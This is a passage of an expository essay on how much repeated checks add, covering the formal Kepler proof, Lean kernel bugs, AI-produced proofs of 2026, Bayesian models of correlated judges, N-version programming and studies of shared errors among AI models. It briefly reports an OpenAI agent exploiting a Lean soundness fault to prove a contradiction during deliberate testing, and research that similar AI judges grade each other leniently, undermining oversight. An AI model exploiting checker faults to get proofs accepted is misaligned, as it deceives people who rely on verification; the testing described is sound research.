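The HOL Light work also checked one of Isabelle's definitions. In Isabelle, a plane graph is any graph that a drawing algorithm can produce, while the HOL Light part of the proof defines planarity by Euler's formula. To connect the two definitions, Hales had to verify the algorithm in HOL Light. The verification would have failed if the algorithm had missed graphs that the proof needed. He describes the work as "a very unpleasant experience" because the algorithm came from an old Java program that he hadn't written with formal proof in mind.

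In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Alexey Solovyev took steps towards proving the list complete in HOL Light as well. Solovyev's tests suggested that the computation might take 3,000 hours. If someone finishes this work, two assistants will have checked the list, and the proof will no longer depend on the hand translation.

### What people really checked twice

At least three groups have run every part of the verification: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. A second run of the inequalities at Radboud University in October 2014 took 9,370 processor-hours over six days and gave identical results. These runs used the same proof scripts and assistants, so they are good evidence against hardware faults but little evidence against other kinds of error.

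The replay in HOL Zero made more of a difference. Mark Adams exported the logical steps of the text part from HOL Light and checked them with HOL Zero's own kernel. Hales and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". That is too strong if it means the whole proof, because the exported version assumes the results of all three computations. It is more reasonable for the text part, although HOL Zero uses the same kind of logic as HOL Light and the replay used the same definitions.

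The 1998 proof provides another partial check. Hales and Ferguson had each written a program for the inequalities, one in C and one in C++, and compared the results to find bugs. Hales then changed much of the proof before formalising it. He adopted a way of dividing space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, and by his account the inequalities in the formal proof are completely different from those of 1998. The two proofs have the same outline and similar algorithms, but a wrong inequality in one needn't appear in the other.

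For the same reason, the formal proof doesn't certify the original. Hales and colleagues say they can't assert that the 1998 proof or its code is free of errors. They corrected hundreds of small errors during the project. They also found a bug in a symmetry shortcut in the Java program that listed the tame graphs. The 1998 calculations never triggered the bug, so the original list was correct. But in an early draft of the new proof, it made the program miss two graphs, each a possible counterexample that nobody would have ruled out.

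### A fault that extra kernels can't catch

All of these checks assume that the formal statement really is the Kepler conjecture. In HOL Light, it says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number *c* such that a sphere of any radius *r* of at least 1 contains at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

of the balls' centres. A reader can confirm by hand that this makes sense. The sphere has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so at a density of π/√18 it has room for π*r*³/√18 balls. The second term allows for balls near the edge, which matter less and less as *r* grows.

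The reader also has to know that symbols such as π have their usual meanings, so the team proved an extra theorem about the definitions. For π, it states that the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 and so on approaches π/4, and it limits how far apart the two can be after any number of terms. If someone had defined π as 3, HOL Light could not have proved this.

Extra kernels cannot replace this kind of reading. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the statement is wrong and a 1 per cent chance of a fault in each kernel. With one kernel, the total risk is about 2 per cent. A second, independent kernel reduces it to 1.01 per cent, but adding more kernels cannot bring it below 1 per cent, because they all check the same statement.

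In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small Lean files that appear to prove statements such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the files rely on misleading definitions or types, and Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted all three. Only someone who reads the definitions will notice the trick.

An unproved assumption can also go unnoticed as a condition in a theorem. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but if the theorem has the form "if A, then B", the list won't include A. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) notes that finding such conditions requires other checks and mathematical review. The Kepler theorem in HOL Light also has this form, but the team behind it disclosed this and proved the conditions elsewhere.

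Short statements like Kepler's are fairly easy to review. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of a theorem whose statement is much harder to review, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. In Xena, Kevin Buzzard reports that the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. As with the misstated Fermat theorem, this is good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, such as a definition that leaves a group off the list, but not against a definition that lets in too many groups.

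Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. By Buzzard's count, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in about 38 cases, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

### Separate kernels for Lean

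Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels, including nanoda and con-leche, and users can run them all on a project with one command. Each kernel checks the whole proof, whereas HOL Light and Isabelle each checked only part of the proof in Flyspeck. If a bug makes one kernel accept an invalid proof, another may still reject it.

AI systems have made kernel faults much easier to find. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). They fixed the fault behind the Collatz "disproof" six days later. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 later fixed three more soundness faults that OpenAI had found through AI testing. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

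De Moura reports that in another search that summer, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a separate kernel, caught every mistake the system found. This weakens Paulson's case against separate checkers, but it doesn't show that nanoda has caught a faulty proof of a theorem anyone relied on, because Selsam was looking for faults on purpose. An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger these faults, since exploiting them takes a program that sends unusual definitions straight to the kernel. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs without being asked to.

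A second program is more useful if it also has a different author. *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that soundness bugs usually occur where the developer never thought of the possible error. The developer's own tests will miss these errors too, but someone else who writes a kernel from scratch may think of them.

Replaying a compiled proof through the same kernel can still show whether anything entered the file without a normal check, according to *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The audit cites a report by Rubinstein in which Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules on replay.

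The title of that audit refers to a definition in the proof's code that is true of everything, so it imposes no condition. Its name appears in ten statements and twelve proofs. Such a definition can mislead people about what an intermediate result achieves, but it doesn't put the final theorem in doubt, because the kernels checked every step and the final statement is the standard one.

Checking everything several times may become harder. De Moura says that one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to developments of that size.

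### How people certified the AI proofs of 2026

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which included some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. At the time of the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. If a paper's Lean code stated its main theorem, that code was at first almost the only reason to believe the result.

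Some results have had a fuller check. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s which implies that a formula called the permanent can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the two lower bounds on that number. Anthropic's grows like the exponential of (log *n*)^(4/3) and OpenAI's like the exponential of (log *n*)^(5/4), so the proofs must differ somewhere. Either bound is enough to prove the conjecture, so if one proof had a mistake, the conjecture would still be proved unless the other had the same mistake.

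People did the second check for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If the value varies at all, some single bit must have a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

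The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. Four theorists, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. They had already proved a special case of the conjecture's main consequence in August.

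When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it. He had reason to be careful, because in 2019 he had blogged about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong.

Lean and the four readers each checked the whole argument, and they are likely to make different mistakes. A kernel doesn't skip tedious cases the way Kempe's readers did, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Experts who read the written proof can judge what it proves, even if the Lean statement is wrong. The two checks aren't completely independent, because the readers probably knew that Lean had accepted the proof, which may have made them more willing to let a difficult step pass.

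## How much does an extra agreeing judge add?

Readers who probably knew that Lean had accepted the Aaronson–Ambainis proof add less support than readers who had never heard of Lean's result. We can use probability theory to quantify the difference, but only if we specify how the judges' errors depend on one another.

### Judges with independent errors

A claim that is as likely to be true as false has odds of 1 to 1. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time accepts a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, so acceptance is nine times as likely if the claim is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds are multiplied by this ratio, so one acceptance raises them to 9 to 1.

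If the judges' errors are independent, the second judge still has only a 0.1 chance of accepting a false claim that the first has accepted, so its agreement multiplies the odds by nine again. Three agreeing judges give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, and ten give almost 3.5 billion to 1. But if the claim had only a 1 per cent chance of being true beforehand, its odds start at 1 to 99, and three independent judges raise them to about 7 to 1.

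When ten judges agree and each is wrong one time in ten, the odds that they are right come to 3.5 billion to one, assuming they have no common source of error. Even a small chance that they do have one makes those odds far lower.

### When the judges may have copied

The judges in the example might also share a source that is right 90 per cent of the time. With probability *c*, they all copy this source. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. An observer sees the verdicts but not how the judges reached them. Each judge is still right 90 per cent of the time, so the observer couldn't detect the copying from one judge's past record.

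The number *c* is also the correlation between two judges' errors. Write *e* for the error rate, here 0.1. Two judges are both wrong if they copied and the source was wrong, or if they judged separately and each made a mistake. The probability of this is

*ce* + (1 − *c*)*e*².

If the judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability *e*². With copying, the probability is higher by *ce*(1 − *e*), which is the covariance of their errors. Dividing the covariance by the variance of one judge's errors, *e*(1 − *e*), gives a correlation of *c*. If the judges copy half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

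The odds after *n* judges have all accepted the claim are the probability of unanimous acceptance if the claim is true, divided by the probability of unanimous acceptance if it is false:

[*c* × 0.9 + (1 − *c*) × 0.9ⁿ] / [*c* × 0.1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.1ⁿ].

At *c* = 0.5, three judges give 0.8145/0.0505, or about 16 to 1. Ten judges give 0.624/0.050, which is only 12.5 to 1.

| Judges, all agreeing | Odds if *c* = 0 | Odds if *c* = 0.1 | Odds if *c* = 0.5 |
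|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 43 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 729 | 68 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 62 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 40 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion | 20 | 10.2 |

A one in ten chance of copying is enough to bring the odds from ten judges down from 3.5 billion to 40.

The odds fall after the third judge because unanimity in a large panel is evidence of copying. Ten independent judges all get a true claim right only 35 per cent of the time, while judges who copy always agree. At *c* = 0.5, the probability that the judges copied rises from 50 per cent to 58 per cent if three agree, 74 per cent if ten agree, and over 99 per cent if fifty agree. Judges who copied all repeat the source's opinion, so as copying becomes more likely, the odds fall back towards the 9 to 1 of a single judge.

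In this example, a split vote can even be much better evidence than a unanimous one. If nine judges accept the claim and one rejects it, they can't have copied. The one rejection cancels one of the nine acceptances, and the remaining eight give odds of 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. The inference is weaker with real judges, because nine could copy while the tenth thinks alone. Still, anyone impressed by a panel's unanimity should want to know how often its members disagree on other questions.

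### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each juror has the same probability of voting correctly, that this probability is more than one half, and that the jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a jury of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a jury of 101.

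Judges who may copy one source don't meet the independence condition. At *c* = 0.5, they copy half the time. The majority of a very large panel is right 90 per cent of the time when the judges copy and almost always when they work separately, so adding judges can't raise its overall accuracy above 95 per cent.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that Condorcet's independence condition can fail even if no juror copies another. Jurors hear the same witnesses and look at the same exhibits. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it may mislead all of them. Similarly, if ten jurors have wrongly voted to acquit a guilty defendant, the evidence in court was probably misleading, so the eleventh juror is likely to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's condition, once we knew the defendant was guilty, the first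 ten votes would not help us predict the eleventh.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. The votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, which is a different condition from Condorcet's. An ideal observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without knowing the truth, and each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the same conclusion. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches certainty. But the ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it above that.

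Their formula for a unanimous vote shows the limit. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time, each juror reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. One vote for guilt gives odds of about 4.6 to 1, because both the evidence and the juror can be wrong. Two votes give 8.1 to 1, three give 8.9 to 1, and the odds never pass 9 to 1. If the court convicts only when guilt is at least 95 per cent probable, which needs odds of 19 to 1, a unanimous guilty vote is not enough, however many jurors there are.

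The first few jurors do help here because they correct one another's misreadings, but they can't correct the evidence. Similarly, extra kernels can catch a false step in the formal Kepler proof, but they all check the same formal statement. Dietrich and List contrast the courtroom with a case in which each juror sees the crime from a different place and so brings new evidence. Condorcet's theorem could apply to such a jury, but only if the new evidence never ran out.

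Their result also assumes that jurors use only the shared evidence. Courts require this, but other panels may not. In the copying example, the odds can rise above 9 to 1 because the judges sometimes do their own work.

### Averages and pairs

Some panels give scores instead of yes or no verdicts. Ten judges might each rate how wrong a lie was on a scale from 0 to 10, with the average taken as the panel's score. If their errors are correlated, this average is less precise than the average of ten independent scores. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise.

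To find it, let *v* be the variance of one judge's error and *r* the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*. The average of *n* correlated judges has variance (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). These are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. The effective number of judges stays below 1/*r*, here 2, however large the panel is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the same formula to a panel of ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 and gets an effective number of about 3.5.

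The effective number measures only the precision of an average. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also doesn't give the odds after a unanimous vote. Treating ten judges as 1.8 independent ones would give odds of 9 to the power of 1.8, or about 52 to 1, but the true odds in the copying example were 12.5 to 1. The effective number also keeps rising as the panel grows, while the odds after a unanimous vote fall.

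With only two judges, it is simpler to calculate how often they will both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between these errors, then the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

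The first term is the rate of false agreement if errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If one judge accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, both accept 0.5 per cent of them when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds almost 2 percentage points, and false agreement rises to about 2.5 per cent. It can't exceed 5 per cent, because the better judge accepts only 5 per cent of false claims.

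Correlated errors make one judge less useful for checking another. If the errors are independent, the weaker judge disagrees with 90 per cent of the better judge's wrong acceptances, so a reviewer who looks into every disagreement will find those errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the reviewer will find only about half of the wrong acceptances.

Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse judge may also be less accurate. If we replace the judge who accepts 5 per cent of false claims with one whose errors are completely independent but who accepts 25 per cent, false agreement is 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent again, so the lower accuracy cancels all of the gain from independence.

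### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers had a practical reason to ask whether people who work separately make independent errors. In the late 1970s they began to consider N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer acts on the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part helps because parts often wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this benefit doesn't obviously carry over to software, because software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear.

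Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but couldn't discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

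Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

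Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so a bad habit picked up from a teacher at one of them wasn't the explanation. Some students had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but a computer that rounds its numbers can get borderline cases wrong.

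Programs that shared a mistake could still fail on different inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The rest of the code differed, so the same misunderstanding mostly caused failures on different inputs in each program.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from their experiment, which covered only one task and programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its supporters still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

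Testing can't easily justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it. The question is relevant again because language models have made extra programs easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people who now generate many versions from one specification.

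### Questions that are hard for everyone

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains how programmers working separately can produce programs with correlated failures. The model allows some inputs to be harder than others. For each input, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on it. Programmers work independently, so two programs both fail on that input with probability θ². The rate of joint failure over all inputs is the average of θ², which is greater than the square of the average θ unless θ is the same for every input.

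Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 runs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million runs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. This happens even though the programmers never met or copied each other, because they find the same things difficult.

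This fits the surprisingly similar answers the students gave when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem they found hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggest another possible cause, which is that compilers and tests may catch careless, one-off slips more easily, so the faults that survive are mostly misunderstandings that many people share. Both explanations could be true.

Hard questions and copying can produce the same correlation between judges' errors but very different odds that a unanimous panel is right. Suppose 2 questions in every 11 are hard, and judges are always right on the easy ones but independently wrong 55 per cent of the time on the hard ones. Each judge is right 90 per cent of the time, and the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.5, as in the copying example. But if ten of these judges agree, the odds that they are right are almost 1,800 to 1, compared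 with 12.5 to 1 in the copying example. They would probably have split on a hard question, so their agreement suggests that the question was easy.

Some questions may also be traps that every judge gets wrong. Suppose 5 per cent are traps, errors on the others are independent, and each judge is still right 90 per cent of the time overall. Ten agreeing judges then give odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the claim. Sixty give about 3 to 4, which makes the claim less likely than it was before anyone judged it, because at least one of sixty judges would almost certainly get an ordinary question wrong.

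How strongly a panel's agreement supports its answer therefore depends on both the average correlation between judges and whether they merely struggle with the same questions or confidently give the same wrong answers. Either could happen with moral questions. A hard dilemma may divide a panel, but a prejudice that every judge absorbed from the same writing would lead them all to the same wrong answer with confidence.

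### Does a follower's opinion count?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a novice who can't judge a subject shouldn't side with an opinion just because more experts hold it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if the hearer knows that all four accepted it uncritically.

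Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y both accept a claim H. The factor by which their agreement raises the odds of H is

When X and Y both accept, the odds that H is true are multiplied by [P(X accepts, if H is true) / P(X accepts, if H is false)] × [P(Y accepts, if X accepts and H is true) / P(Y accepts, if X accepts and H is false)].

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X is right, because the bracket is then 0.8/0.8. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

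The same bracket explains the copying example. At *c* = 0.5, the second judge's agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.7 instead of 9, and the third's by only 1.04. The fourth's multiplies them by slightly less than 1, because once three judges have agreed, the fourth is slightly more likely to agree if the claim is false than if it is true.

Goldman thinks another expert's agreement can add weight in two ways. The expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or the expert may listen to a colleague's reasons, look for objections the colleague hadn't considered, and agree only after answering them. Both kinds of expert might have rejected the claim if it had been false. But Goldman doubts that a novice can assume this, since the same few authorities often influence people in one field.

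In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's general principle. Coady thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption and the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. Coady also thinks the principle's failure matters for what people should believe about rumours.

A follower can be informative in at least one way, by having chosen that guru. Suppose a novice thinks a guru is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent, which makes the guru's word 70 per cent reliable on average. Someone then looks into the guru and becomes a follower, without ever examining any of the guru's claims. If such people accept good gurus 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent, the chance that this guru is good rises from a half to two thirds, and the guru's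 word becomes about 77 per cent reliable.

Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) explains it with a story about a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If he first checks her working, or at least satisfies himself that she is good at logic, his agreement seems to count for something. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous dependence. She agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copies blindly, but says this is because he isn't thinking rationally and so isn't Beth's equal as a judge. On this view, there is no need for a special rule against dependent opinions.

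Lackey also argues that partly dependent opinions can each count as evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with two experts who base a belief partly on the same new book. Each expert also reads the book with specialist knowledge, so a novice who hears both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears only one of them.

Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. Millions of people judge a chick's sex from the way it struts, using a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Dawn uses head movements, a method that is also right 90 per cent of the time. When Dawn calls a chick female and the millions call it male, an onlooker has no reason to prefer either answer. Although the millions are rational and may have discovered their method separately, their agreement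 counts only once because they all use the same method.

On Barnett's account, the value of an agreement depends on whether the onlooker could have predicted it. If it was certain in advance that Chad would agree with Beth, his agreement adds nothing. This also covers the case in which Chad checks that Beth is reliable before copying her answer. His trust in her is evidence, but it would be equally good evidence if he fell ill and missed the exam. Once the onlooker knows that he trusts her, his copying her answer adds nothing.

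Agreement from a judge who checks another's answer adds some evidence, but less than agreement reached independently. In Barnett's example, Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. If an equally good student worked alone and agreed, the odds would rise to 25 to 1. If Chad instead checks Beth's answer and catches half of her mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1.

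Agreement can be worth more than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. If Beth and Chad are never wrong about the same question, then any answer they agree on must be right. Their errors then have a negative correlation (−0.2 with these numbers), and the formula for false agreement gives zero. The ideal second judge is therefore one who errs on different questions from the first.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldman's formula gives a follower no weight only if the hearer has already taken into account everything that led the follower to agree. Coady and Lackey are right that hearers often haven't done this in real life, but Barnett shows that when they have, more people agreeing adds no weight, even among perfectly sensible people.

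### Ruling out a rival explanation

Scientists rarely know the correlation between the errors of two experiments, yet they often have a good idea of which experiment to do next. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) explains how they choose, using the example of Robert Brown, a botanist who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. To check whether the motion was peculiar to that plant, Brown tried pollen from others, and it jiggled too. To check whether the particles moved because they came from living things, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later scientists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. The best remaining explanation was that the liquid consists of molecules in constant motion.

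These experiments weren't independent in the statistical sense. The pollen test and the mineral test both used water and much the same equipment, so a fault in one would be a reason to doubt the other. The mineral test was still valuable, because if life had caused the motion, the powdered stone from the Sphinx would have stayed still. According to Schupbach, a further check helps when there is a rival explanation that earlier checks haven't ruled out, and the new check would probably give the same result as before if the main hypothesis is true but a different one if the rival is true.

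Schupbach's account is one theory of why repeated results are convincing, and Lehtinen notes in a forthcoming paper that philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, such agreement confirms. But the account is useful for mathematics because it treats proofs and calculations, like experiments, as ways of detecting a result. It explains why Fijavž's Pascal programs were a better check on the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem than another run of the original C programs. A bug in the C code was one possible explanation of the original result, and only new code was likely to rule it out. Gonthier's work in Coq was needed to rule out a mistake in the paper itself.

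On this account, the order of the checks matters. Once Fijavž's programs had agreed with the originals, a third program based on the same paper would have added much less, even if its author had never seen the others. By then, the bug in the C code was no longer a likely explanation, and a third program couldn't have exposed a mistake in the paper.

Schupbach's test also suggests adding a judge with no connection to the panel's source when the ten judges all agree and *c* = 0.5. Their odds are 12.5 to 1, which leaves a 7 per cent chance that the claim is false, almost entirely because the judges may have copied a source that was wrong. An eleventh judge from the same panel would agree in that case too, and its agreement slightly lowers the odds, to 12.1 to 1. An unconnected judge who is also right 90 per cent of the time would reject the false claim nine times out of ten. If that judge agrees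 with the panel, the odds rise to about 112 to 1.

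## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

A panel's agreement is more convincing when its judges are independent of one another. Where trusted correct answers exist, researchers can test whether AI systems from rival companies are independent in this way. They give many systems the same questions, mark the answers and check whether the systems get the same questions wrong. Most of these questions are about academic subjects, language, law or mathematics, where people disagree less about the correct answers than they would on moral questions.

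### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to every question. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

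Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models matched 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random picks.

Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so when two students who had never met both missed a question, they would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than the third of the time expected from random picking. Plausible wrong options don't as easily explain why some pairs of models match more often than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the matching rate by about 7 percentage points, and so did having the same underlying architecture. Accurate models also matched more often than inaccurate ones,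 even when they had different makers and designs.

This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. For yes-or-no verdicts, that is all that matters, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that covers both how often models are wrong together and whether they give the same wrong answer. It starts with how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so the measure subtracts that overlap. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Unrelated models score 0 and models that always agree score 1.

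They applied the measure to 130 models and sorted them into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its band from other developers, to avoid counting models that a company had built from one another. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark written answers from two other models without an answer key. It judged 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model by the same developer, to be correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen. Across nine markers, a model got higher marks if its mistakes resembled the marker's, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

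### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "The dog is asleep" contradicts "The dog is running". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the correct answer.

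The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The equivalent number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of language questions, and 1.99 on a test in which the judges chose the better of two AI-written replies.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and that answer was right 90.9 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. If their errors were independent, they would all have been wrong on less than one pair on average. The most common mistake on these pairs was to label a pair a contradiction when most people hadn't.

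The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member, Qwen3-32B. If the judges had been equally accurate but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94 per cent. On the other three tests the best single judge beat the panel, although nobody could have identified that judge without an answer key.

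People share mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten human raters are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the models. Kohli simulated the raters by drawing ten labels at random for each sentence pair from the distribution of the hundred people's answers, which treats raters as interchangeable. The simulated raters can share errors only because some pairs divide people more than others do. The estimate therefore leaves out any habit that a real person carries from one question to the next.

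The answer key also favours people, because each answer is the label they chose most often. If most people misread a sentence, the key contains the misreading, and models that read it correctly are marked wrong. The comparison suggests that models share more errors than people do on this task, but it doesn't reliably show how many more.

### Stronger models share more of their mistakes

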